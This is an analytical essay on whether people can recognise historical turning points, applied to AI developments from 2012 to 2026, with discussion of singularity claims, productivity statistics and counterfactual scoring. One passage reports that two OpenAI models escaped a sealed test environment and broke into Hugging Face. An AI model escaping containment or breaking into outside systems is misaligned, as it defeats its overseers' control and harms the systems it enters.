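MacAskill never completely dismissed the idea that the most influential time is now. In his 2019 forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he wrote that significant resources should plausibly go to acting as if it were true, whether its probability was 30% or 0.1%. Readers could not tell where in that range his own estimate fell. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* regrets that his later paper does not say what probability he gave the idea before and after weighing the evidence.

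By 2025 he had largely changed his mind. He told 80,000 Hours that he had been informally comparing two ways of predicting the world. One is to assume that broad trends will continue and that our time is not special. The other is to work out what is driving events, even if that implies a sharp break in the trend. He thought the second had done better on the spread of the coronavirus, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. He also thought the evidence about AI had become far better since 2017, as models were now doing well on tests of machine learning research.

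This partly answers the point about fishiness, since people who have often been right are less likely to be reasoning badly. But he kept no formal record, and said he wished he had. He also acknowledged that superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, do not share many of his views. The successes he listed were about trends over a few years. Nobody has a record of judging which events will still matter in a million years, so these successes fall far short of justifying a Bayes factor of 10 million.

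His more specific argument doesn't need a factor that large. Companies are rapidly increasing their spending on AI from a tiny share of the economy to a large one. That can happen only once, so he expects faster progress towards AGI over the next five to ten years than in any other decade. This is a reason to pick out particular years, and anyone can check it against figures for investment and computing power. If spending levelled off long before AGI, the argument would point to a different decade.

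*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a more recent paper of his from Forethought, the research centre where he now works, compares how much people could achieve if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Assuming that AI does not take over, it estimates that the future would be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a slower transition makes an extreme concentration of power less likely. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore need to cut it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. The estimates are rough, but differences of this size are far smaller than the eighteen orders of magnitude in the base-rate argument.

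In Forethought's July 2026 conversation *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson made the case that large donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, not before it. Investments might grow 10 to 100 times by then, and donors could pay for AI workers instead of struggling to hire people. MacAskill worried that waiting might fail if giving money away well takes years of practice that AI cannot shorten.

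*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, from the charitable funding platform Manifund, reports that MacAskill would have a large donor give away about 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. It recommends 30–50% instead, partly because other future donors also hold shares in AI companies. A donor whose billion dollars is half of this year's giving might later have ten billion, but other donors' money would have grown so much that the ten billion would be only about 1% of the total. Manifund also expects humans to have lost much of their influence by the time MacAskill wants to spend. Both sides now think the most important years are close, but they disagree about whether the better opportunities come before or after 2030.

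### 2018 or 2028?

Neither MacAskill nor Mogensen compares the late 2010s with the late 2020s, but it follows from their arguments that starting probabilities based on how many people will ever live are nearly the same for 2018 and 2028. The world had about 7.7 billion people in 2018 and will have perhaps 8.4 billion in 2028, so a person chosen at random from all of history is about 9% more likely to be alive in the later year. A rule like Ord's would favour 2018, but only slightly, because the number of people ever born grows by about 1% in ten years.

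Fishiness also counts against both dates. The claim that news feeds decided humanity's fate in 2017 is as extraordinary as the claim that superintelligence will decide it in 2028, and both dates fall within the lifetime of the person making the claim. The base-rate argument is a reason to doubt both claims, without favoring either, and to take seriously that the most influential time may be centuries away.

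Much weaker evidence is enough to choose between the two dates. If they start out equally likely, a Bayes factor of 10 makes one of them ten times as likely as the other. Measurements of how feeds affected voters, or of how fast AI is speeding up its own development, could plausibly provide a factor of 10, though they could never provide a factor of 10 million.

The argument from growing knowledge slightly favours 2028, because people understand AI better than in 2018. But the argument is about influence, and not understanding AI as well may have made the late 2010s less influential without making them less pivotal.

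The answer depends partly on whose beliefs we use to measure the influence of people in the past, a question Mogensen raised. He suggests asking what they would have chosen if they had tried to do the most good with the beliefs they had, and then judging that choice by what we know now. When Facebook began to favour comments in its ranking in 2018, its executives said that conversation was better for users than passive scrolling. An executive who sincerely wanted to help might well have made the same change. If the change harmed democracies, the decision was pivotal, but a well-meaning executive could not have been expected to do much good with it.

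## Can people recognise a turning point while living through it?

An argument the philosopher Arthur Danto made in 1965 implies that Facebook's executives could not have worked out what historians would one day say about 2018, however much they knew. Danto imagined an *ideal chronicler*, who knows about everything as soon as it happens, including people's private thoughts, and immediately writes it all down.

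On 23 May 1618, Protestant nobles threw two of the emperor's governors and a secretary out of a window of Prague Castle. Danto's ideal chronicler, who records everything as it happens, including people's thoughts, could have described the event in full. But the chronicler could not have written "the Thirty Years War began in 1618", because that description depends on the peace that came in 1648. Danto called sentences that describe an event in terms of a later one *narrative sentences*, and they are common in history books.

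Claims about pivotal moments are often narrative sentences too. "Humanity lost its chance to control AI in 2017" describes 2017 in terms of a future that has not happened yet, so nobody can know today that it is true.

People can still predict, though. In August 2026, an astronomer could correctly call that month's solar eclipse over Spain the first of three in under two years, because astronomers know when eclipses will come. Danto's argument shows that recognising a turning point requires a forecast. Researchers can separately test how good people are at such forecasts.

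### Two million diplomatic cables

*Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people can recognise a turning point while living through it, using 1,952,029 cables that American diplomats and the State Department sent between 1973 and 1979. Most were about routine matters such as travel plans. Decades later, the department's historians chose 1,723 of them, or 0.09%, for the official record of American foreign policy.

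The researchers estimated how important each cable had seemed at the time from 22 labels attached to it, such as how secret or urgent it was and whether it was meant for the president or secretary of state. They gave each label a weight and added up the weights.

Of the ten cables with the highest scores, eight concerned major events such as the Iranian Revolution and Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia. Across the whole collection, the highest-scoring cables were four percentage points more likely than the lowest-scoring ones to enter the official record. That is a large difference when the average cable had a 0.09% chance, so the diplomats had some sense of what would matter. In a sample with equal numbers of chosen and unchosen cables, the score usually distinguished the two. But historic cables are so rare that even a fairly good predictor mostly selects ordinary ones.

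The researchers then came as close as they could to building an ideal chronicler. They trained a machine-learning model on the historians' choices from 1973 to 1978, using the labels and full text of the cables. They then tested how well it could find the 168 chosen cables among about 320,000 from 1979. The table compares its results with those of the contemporary score, with each method set to its best balance between wrong picks and missed cables.

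| Method | Cables picked | Right | Wrong | Historic cables missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contemporary score | 770 | 17 | 753 | 151 |
| Machine-learning model | 200 | 27 | 173 | 141 |

About one in 45 of the contemporary score's picks was right, compared with one in seven of the model's. The score's worst mistakes were mostly secret cables, often marked for urgent or high-level attention, that historians later did not choose. The model relied more on a cable's subject. It ranked a cable about Saddam Hussein's hold on power in the top 0.03%, although the sender had not marked it as urgent. The model may have done better than the table shows, because 83 of its wrong picks covered the same subjects as its right ones, and the historians may have chosen a different cable on the same events.

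The model still missed most of the historic cables. It gave one of its lowest scores to a cable that was part of a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. The sender had filed the cable as an unclassified administrative matter. It now looks like part of the history of gay rights, largely because of what happened after 1979. A 2017 memo on how many likes an angry-face reaction should count for would probably have looked just as routine.

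The historian Matthew Connelly, one of the researchers, blamed the false alarms on "a kind of narcissism of the present" in an interview for Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019). That may be a little unfair to the diplomats, who marked a cable urgent because someone had to act on it that day, not because they were guessing what historians would want. In the same article, the sociologist Emily Erikson pointed out that the official record also reflects the judgement of only a few historians. The exact error rates therefore don't carry over to other predictions, such as those about AI. But the excess of false alarms fits MacAskill's point that it is fishy when people conclude that their own time is the most important in history.

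### How long a break takes to show

Some turning points change a figure that people already record, such as productivity growth. An observer then only has to judge whether the recent numbers reflect more than chance, without guessing what historians will think. The statistician E. S. Page published a method for this in 1954, to help factories notice when a machine had started to make bad parts.

Suppose productivity normally grows by 1.5% a year, and someone wants to know as soon as possible if the rate has risen to 2.5%. Growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Each year, the observer works out how much more likely that year's figure would be at the new rate than at the old one, takes the logarithm, and adds it to a running sum:

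new sum = old sum + ln [P(figure, if the rate is 2.5%) / P(figure, if the rate is 1.5%)]

If the sum falls below zero, the observer resets it to zero, so decades of normal growth don't hide a recent change. When the sum reaches a chosen threshold, the method raises an alarm.

If the yearly variation follows a bell curve, the amount to add is 0.44 × (growth − 2). A year of 3.5% growth adds 0.67, and a year of 1% growth subtracts 0.44. A low threshold catches a real change sooner but causes more false alarms. The delay is roughly

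delay ≈ ln(accepted time between false alarms) / information gained per year

The information gained per year is the average amount the sum rises each year after the change. Here it is the square of the change divided by twice the variance, or 1² / (2 × 1.5²) = 0.22. If the observer accepts one false alarm a century, the threshold is ln(100), or 4.6. Detection then takes 4.6 / 0.22, or about 20 years.

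| Rise in yearly growth | Information per year | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.06 | 83 years |
| 1 point | 0.22 | 21 years |
| 2 points | 0.89 | 5 years |
| 10 points | 22 | The first year or so |

A rise twice as large takes a quarter of the time to detect. England's productivity growth began around 1600 at about 0.2% a year. Even with annual statistics as steady as those in the example, detecting that growth would have taken about 500 years, according to the formula.

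The formula is approximate and overstates the delay for small changes. With a threshold of 4.6, the method takes about 20 years to detect the one-point rise, but it gives a false alarm only about once every nine centuries. A lower threshold that actually gave one false alarm a century would cut the delay to about 10 years. But the method assumes that the observer knows the old rate, the new rate and the usual variation, and that nobody revises the figures later. It also doesn't show why growth changed or how long the change will last.

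In February 2026, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that AI's effect on productivity was "finally visible". He estimated that American productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). In the example, a year of 2.7% growth adds only 0.31 to the sum, so it would take about fifteen such years in a row to raise an alarm. Brynjolfsson may be right about AI, but one year of faster growth is very weak evidence that he is.

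Official dates for American recessions come late for similar reasons. A committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research decides when each recession started and ended, and it waits until it is unlikely to have to revise the date. It announced in December 2008 that a recession had begun a year earlier. By then, the investment bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed. The economy shrank so abruptly in 2020 that the committee needed only four months to announce that a recession had started in February. But that recession had already ended in April, and the committee didn't announce its end until July 2021.

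### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2017 draft of an article published in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus defined a singularity as the time when the economy starts to grow by more than 20% a year. Anyone would notice growth like that within a year, so he tested for changes that should come before it.

Nordhaus mainly argued that an economy can't run on computation alone. People also need things like food and energy, and they "cannot eat the electronic output" of their iPhones, as he put it. If computers can't replace workers and materials in making these things, ever cheaper computing will eventually make little difference to growth. If they can, companies will keep replacing people with machines, and a growing share of the country's income will go to the machines' owners.

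Nordhaus proposed six tests, which ask whether:

- capital can easily replace labour
- productivity growth is speeding up
- capital's share of income is rising
- the amount of capital is growing ever faster relative to output
- computers and software are becoming a larger share of all capital
- official statistics are missing a surge in productivity

Of Nordhaus's tests for an approaching economic singularity, only two were positive, and only weakly: capital's share of income, and the share of computers and software in total capital. When he extrapolated those two trends, the singularity was at least a century away, and he concluded that it was "not near". But his data ended around 2014, and extrapolating from them could not predict any later break in the trends.

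Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which now updates the tests every month. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of them and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of twelve indicators. For each one, the researchers fit a trend to the years up to 2019. They then simulate how the indicator might have moved by chance if its trend had gone flat in 2010. They count the latest actual figure as strong evidence of a transformation if it is higher than 95% of the simulations, and as mild evidence if it is higher than 80%.

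In its July 2026 update, the lab rated two indicators as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral, and found "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". It rated growth in output, output per hour and overall efficiency as neutral. The lab saw no break in productivity growth, five months after its director wrote that the take-off was visible.

Six of the twelve indicators came out as mild or strong, when two or three would be expected by chance alone. But some of the six overlap, since three involve software or computing equipment. The two strong ones, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in companies' assets, have been rising since long before ChatGPT. The comparison starts from their 2010 level, so they can count as strong evidence without any recent change of direction.

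The results suggest that the economic transformation Christiano expects before superintelligence had not clearly begun by mid-2026, but they are not evidence against the sudden arrival Yudkowsky expects.

### Claims that the singularity has begun

Several technology executives have nevertheless announced that the singularity is here. In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and nothing that crosses it can return. An astronaut falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special at the boundary, so the comparison suggests that people might not recognise a turning point in AI as they pass it.

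Altman's only evidence about the pace of research was that scientists reported being two or three times as productive as before AI. Such reports can be badly wrong. In an experiment that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

Altman also made dated predictions, which are easier to check. He expected 2026 to bring systems that could "figure out novel insights", and this came true when AI made mathematical discoveries that year. He thought robots that do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. But someone who expected AI to keep improving steadily could have made the same predictions without believing that a takeoff had started. Altman himself described progress as "one smooth curve", which would have no break that a statistical test could detect.

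In July 2026, Sam Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*). Elon Musk also declared that we are in the singularity. The analyst Brian Jackson disagreed in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, pointing out that the models were pursuing a task people had given them and that OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson specified what was missing, which was AI that sets its own goals and can keep itself running.

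Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that by December, Altman was saying humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Within eighteen months, he had placed its start in the past, the present and the future. He added that GDP may fall while people's quality of life improves a great deal, because AI will make so many things cheaper. That could happen, since GDP counts what people pay, but it means that even a shrinking economy would not show that he was wrong. He also expected AI to end the common cold, but gave no date by which to check that prediction.

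The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* that "none of them has actually defined what they mean." That is a fair criticism of Altman, but the payments company Stripe came closer to a definition. In August, Stripe (2026) told its investors that it had decided to treat 1 January 2026 as the start of the singularity because it "simply saw a large inflection in long-run trends", such as the number of new companies.

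*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports some figures that Stripe gave Fortune. The number of companies incorporating through Stripe's service more than doubled, and new sign-ups rose 50% in a year, the largest increase ever. The typical new customer in 2026 was also earning 50% more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. With so many customers, Stripe can detect a change like this within months, while productivity statistics might take years to show one.

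The change is probably real, but it is narrow. Stripe acknowledges in its letter that its customers are not typical companies, and Kahn cites an analysis of census data in which one-person firms rose 20% while the creation of larger firms stayed about the same. Applications to start a business in the United States also rose by about half between 2019 and 2021, but that was because of the pandemic and was not seen as a singularity. If most of the new firms closed within a few years or never hired anyone, Stripe's inflection would look much less important. Still, it may be sensible for a company deciding which products to build to act before anyone can know whether those firms will last or hire.

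Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that 2026 had brought "convincing evidence" that the singularity had begun. He defined the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. In the text of the speech (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*), he mentioned AI-designed viruses and drugs, AI that operates laboratory equipment, and solutions to old mathematical problems. He also said that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

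These examples show that AI can do research, but none of them measures how fast science as a whole is moving, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. Clark pointed to a better measure, research output per researcher, which he noted has been falling for half a century, as Bloom and colleagues found with computer chips. If Clark is right, that trend should reverse, even after counting the cost of running the AI. If it hasn't reversed in most fields by the early 2030s, he will have been wrong, or at least early.

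Mathematics already comes close to his definition. Kahn reports that in October OpenAI released 722 papers addressing more than 370 open problems, and that mathematicians may need months or years to work through them. But mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a proof without waiting for an experiment.

At the end of November, *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) based a similar claim on six days of news. In that time, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. Anthropic and OpenAI also posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture within five hours of each other, and a historian used AI to identify the likely artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes.

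Any collection of impressive events from a single week can raise false alarms, as the diplomats' urgent cables did. The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence than the rest because people chose it beforehand, so it couldn't have been picked to fit the conclusion. Bauschard cites Yudkowsky's remark that for decades it was the problem people most often named as the warning sign of dangerously capable AI. Still, it was a sign of what AI can do, while Bauschard's claim is about a loop in which AI's discoveries help to build better AI.

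His evidence for the loop is weaker. One example is OpenAI's proof in October that very large grids of numbers can be multiplied much faster than anyone had known. AI systems multiply such grids constantly. But the algorithms behind earlier records were slower than ordinary methods on grids of any size that people use, so the new record may not make AI cheaper to train. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that people at the AI companies were still choosing research goals and checking results, so the loop was not yet complete.

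A more direct test of the loop is possible. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes measuring

p = percentage increase in the speed of improvement / percentage increase in capability

If a 10% gain in capability makes AI improve 10% faster, p is 1 and capability grows exponentially. If p stays above 1, the speed of improvement rises more than proportionally with capability, and progress outruns any exponential. (In the earlier model of the feedback loop with no shortage of chips, p = 2 − 1/r, so p is above 1 exactly when r is.) The proposal is to estimate p over a moving period, use change detection to identify when it shifts, and accept a claim of singularity only if p is above 1 throughout a period in which physical limits such as power and memory are not holding progress back.

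As with chess ratings, though, the answer depends on the scale. Suppose the length of task an AI can complete doubles every four months. That length grows exponentially when measured in hours, so p is 1, but the number of doublings so far rises by a steady three a year, so on that scale p is 0. People who disagree about whether the singularity has begun would have to choose a scale before they looked at the data.

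To recognise a turning point while living through it, people would also need several years of figures on the speed of research, and AI companies keep most of theirs private. If p rose above 1 inside one of those companies, its staff might know months before any government did.

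## Which moments between 2012 and 2026 pass the tests?

It may take years to get usable figures on 2026, but older moments have already had time to produce an aftermath. At least seven since 2012 have serious supporters:

- AlexNet, 2012. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose team collected the images AlexNet learned from, sees it as the first time that neural networks, large data sets and graphics chips came together.
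- The founding of OpenAI, 2015. Yudkowsky thinks it badly damaged humanity's chances of surviving AI.
- The transformer, 2017. Wired magazine headlined its history of the paper "8 Google Employees Invented Modern AI".
- Ranked feeds and other narrow AI, 2016–2019. This is Harari's "first contact".
- Scaling, 2020. The writer Gwern Branwen took GPT-3 as evidence that making neural networks bigger might be enough to reach human-level AI.
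- ChatGPT, 2022. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) credits OpenAI's products with making public debate about AI concrete.
- AI that does AI research, 2025–2026. Cotra and the AI Futures Project think this may be the start of the loop that leads to superintelligence.

A turning point has to be critical for something. Here, that is how AI develops and who controls it, except that people who place the turning point in the late 2010s care mostly about public debate.

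### Discoveries that several groups were close to

Neural networks would probably have become the standard method for image recognition within a year or two even without AlexNet. In 2011, Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland trained a similar network on graphics chips, and it recognised traffic signs more accurately than people. By 2012, researchers at Microsoft, Google and IBM were also getting better speech recognition from deep networks, but they had learned much of the method from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto, which built AlexNet. The Swiss result is better evidence because that group worked independently of Hinton's.

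The transformer had close rivals too. Until 2017, most language-processing programs read text one word at a time, which made it hard to spread the work over many chips. The transformer processes all the words of a training text at once and uses a method called *attention* to work out how much each word matters to the others. Researchers in Montreal had published attention in 2014. In May 2017, a month before the transformer appeared, a team at Facebook published a translation system that also processed words in parallel, but by a different method.

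Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that switching to the transformer was worth as much as having 3 to 46 times the computing power. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the computing power that goes into training the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If companies had tried to make up for a missing transformer with bigger training runs, the delay in years would have been

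delay = ln(gain) / ln(4.1)

This is about nine months for a gain of 3 and just under three years for a gain of 46. The formula assumes that older designs would have kept improving with size, which is doubtful. OpenAI's researchers found in 2020 that older designs made little use of text more than about a hundred words back, a serious handicap for writing programs or long documents. But the handicap would also have given people a strong reason to look for a better design, and they could have built on attention, which already existed.

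It is less clear that another company would soon have trained something like GPT-3. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, falls smoothly as the model grows:

loss ∝ N^(−0.076)

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model ten times as big has a loss about 16% lower, so a company could estimate how much better a far larger model would be before paying to train it. Researchers at Baidu had already published similar curves for translation, language, images and speech in 2017.

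Hardly anyone had spent much money based on those curves. Even Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote in a 2016 email that huge computer clusters were worth getting but "play a less important role" than ideas. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection drawn mostly from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

The largest language models grew from 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019 to 17 billion a year later, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. At that pace, another company would have reached GPT-3's size by early 2021. But OpenAI had set the pace with GPT-2, and Google, which had far more chips, had only reached 11 billion. Huawei and the Korean company Naver built models slightly larger than GPT-3 in 2021, after seeing that GPT-3 worked. Without OpenAI, someone might have taken the same risk a year later, or five years later.

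### Did OpenAI start the race?

OpenAI (2015) wrote in its founding statement that human-level AI could do enormous good or enormous damage, and that nobody could predict when it would come. When it came, the world would need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. OpenAI would therefore be a non-profit, share any patents and encourage its researchers to publish. Its funders committed $1 billion.

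The founders' emails also show a competitive motive. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In February 2016, Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

Yudkowsky later wrote that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He thought Musk and Altman were worried about who would get AI when the real problem was that nobody knew how to make it safe. If that is right, a second laboratory doesn't protect anyone from the first, and publishing its methods helps a third get started. Sutskever accepted part of this in January 2016, when he wrote to his colleagues that if a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, sharing everything could help "someone unscrupulous", and that OpenAI should become less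 open as it got closer to building AI.

OpenAI almost certainly increased the number of competitors, since its former staff and founders went on to start Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. How much it increased the pace is harder to judge, because its founding researchers were already in great demand. Facebook's laboratory had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year, and Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing "massive counteroffers" to the whole team. Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. Without OpenAI, most of the founding researchers would probably have done similar research at one of those two companies.

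Microsoft also had its own reasons to compete. In 2019, its chief technology officer warned colleagues that the company was years behind Google in training at scale, and Microsoft invested in OpenAI soon afterwards. Without OpenAI, it might have built up its own laboratory or backed someone else. A reasonable guess is that OpenAI brought the open race forward by one to three years and increased the number of companies in it, but nobody can check this.

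People who accept that guess can still disagree about whether the founding was harmful. Yudkowsky thinks a two-year delay would have given people more time to work on safety. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* argues that OpenAI instead reduced the danger by showing people AI while it was still fallible. If companies had kept training at the usual pace but released nothing for two years, the public's first chatbot could have been trained with about 17 times as much compute (4.1²). Yudkowsky's argument is weaker if OpenAI mostly sped up releases rather than the research itself.

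### Rivals with the same product

Other companies besides OpenAI had chatbots in 2022. Google had been testing LaMDA since 2021, and Anthropic had finished a version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it. Even without ChatGPT, someone would very likely have released a popular chatbot by the end of 2023. But Google was cautious about LaMDA, and if it had gone first, it might have introduced the technology slowly, as a feature of its search engine, without setting off a rush of investment.

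Ranked feeds had even more independent sources. Facebook was sorting posts by popularity in 2009, and Twitter and Instagram both moved to ranked feeds in 2016, so removing any one company would have changed little. Ranking itself therefore does badly on counterfactual dependence. The companies had more choice about what their rankings favoured, as Facebook showed when it raised and later cut the weight it gave to angry reactions. The result is less certain if the turning point was the decision to reward engagement, because companies that relied on advertising all had the same reason to make that decision.

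The same is true of AI research in 2025–2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were automating their research at about the same time, so if one had held back, the other would have carried on. A joint decision by companies or governments to limit automated research could have made a difference, but the events it would have changed have not happened yet.

### Where the trends broke

Image recognition has a clear break in 2012. The winning entry in the yearly ImageNet competition got about 28% of images wrong in 2010, 26% in 2011, and 15% in 2012, when AlexNet won.

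The trend in training compute also has a break, but it came earlier. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) found that training compute doubled about every 20 months until around 2010 and about every six months after that. None of the later moments visibly changed that rate. They may still have mattered, because each doubling costs more than the last, and growth might have slowed without the investment that GPT-3 and ChatGPT attracted.

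Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024 on. If it had grown 2.5-fold in 2023 as well, it would have taken almost another year to reach the same level. Epoch connects the surge with ChatGPT and GPT-4, but Nvidia's much faster H100 chip arrived at the same time and would have raised the total anyway. There are signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

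Investment followed about a year later. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta was about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023, then rose to roughly $230 billion in 2024. The jump in data centre spending may have come in 2023, because Amazon was cutting back on warehouses that year, which would have hidden some of the growth. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that these four companies and Oracle would soon spend more on equipment and buildings than their businesses brought in. Growth like that depends on lenders and shareholders, so it could stop quickly.

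The evidence on adoption is uneven. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in two months, which is a clear break. American businesses were slower, with fewer than 4% using AI in September 2023 and just over 9% by mid-2025. The Census Bureau survey that produced these figures had no regular question about AI use until September 2023, so it can't show whether ChatGPT changed the trend. A later break appears in mathematics. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, though only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution. Some of the rise may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to admit using it.

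Feeds had no comparable jump in reach. Facebook grew from about 1.1 billion monthly users at the end of 2012 to 2.5 billion at the end of 2019, adding roughly 160 to 270 million each year.

American productivity growth has sped up, but the change began too early to be credited to AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives growth of 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. The faster period begins three years before ChatGPT, and 2.3% is almost exactly the average since 1947, so the slow years after 2007 may be the exception. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%. It last grew faster in 2020, during the pandemic, for reasons unrelated to AI. Revisions are another reason for caution. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* put growth over the year to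 the third quarter at 2.1%, which the bureau later raised to 2.4%.

White-collar employment shows the clearest break among the economic series. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) reports that the main office-based sectors added 49,000 jobs a month in the decade to April 2023 and then lost 19,000 a month. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that these sectors had 1.5 million fewer jobs than their 2005–2019 trend would predict (Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs after April 2023.

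The size of the gap depends on the baseline years. Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, used 2015–2019 and got a gap twice as large. All of these baselines show a break, but AI is unlikely to have started it. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) puts the peak in November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month. By then, interest rates had been rising since March, and many companies had overhired during the pandemic.

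AI may have deepened the decline since then. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3–8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while in the wider economy it hardly changed. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) describes data in which recent graduates, especially in computer science, faced a job market as tough as in a major recession. However, technology companies were also among the heaviest hirers during the pandemic, so this evidence can't fully separate the two causes.

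### The dates against the tests

In the table, a moment fails the test of counterfactual dependence if much the same course would very likely have followed within about three years without it. Breadth covers only the areas of life that changed within about five years of the moment, because otherwise the earliest moment would get credit for everything that came later.

| Moment | Counterfactual dependence | Openness beforehand | Irreversibility afterwards | Break in trend | Breadth of effect |
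|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | No | Uncertain: a surprise to many, but nobody was choosing between courses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Uncertain: fewer competitors without it, but perhaps the same race later | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Transformer, 2017 | No | Uncertain: Google could have kept it secret, but rivals were close | Yes | No | Yes |
| Narrow AI, 2016–2019 | Uncertain: ranking was coming, but companies could have rewarded other things | Yes | Uncertain: companies can change a ranking, but its effects may last | No | Yes |
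| Scaling, 2020 | Uncertain: others knew the pattern but had not bet on it | Yes | Yes | No | Uncertain: most effects came through ChatGPT |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Uncertain: a rival was likely within a year, but the rush of money was not | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI research by AI, 2025–2026 | Uncertain: the later course has not happened yet | Yes | Uncertain: nobody has seriously tried to go back | Uncertain: visible in AI companies, but not in the economy | Uncertain: too recent |

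Several of the entries for irreversibility rest on failed attempts to reverse a change. Many researchers have tried to replace the transformer, but the leading language models still rely on it. In March 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking companies to stop training larger models for six months, and the companies carried on. Italy blocked ChatGPT that spring and let it return after about a month. New York City's schools banned it that January and lifted the ban in May. OpenAI's board tried to change the company's direction in November 2023 by firing Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days of being fired.

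No moment passes all five tests. AlexNet and the transformer fail the most important one, so they are better described as discoveries that others would soon have made. If a yes counts 2 points, an uncertain entry 1 and a no 0, ChatGPT ranks first among the others with 9. Narrow AI, scaling and AI research by AI follow with 6 each, and the founding of OpenAI has 5.

The order changes if irreversibility counts double and breadth counts half, a reasonable weighting for someone who cares mainly about the long-run future. ChatGPT still leads with 10 points. Scaling is now second with 7.5, followed by the founding of OpenAI with 7 and AI research by AI with 6.5. The late 2010s drop from joint second to last, with 6, because breadth was their highest score.

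These scores are rough judgements, and changing one can move a date far up or down the ranking. In the experiment on X, switching on the ranked feed changed people's opinions, and switching it off did not undo the change. If that holds for societies as well as individuals, the late 2010s pass on irreversibility and rise from last place to second, with 8 points. If Google or Anthropic would have set off the same rush of investment in 2023 without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT fails on counterfactual dependence and drops from first place out of the ranking.
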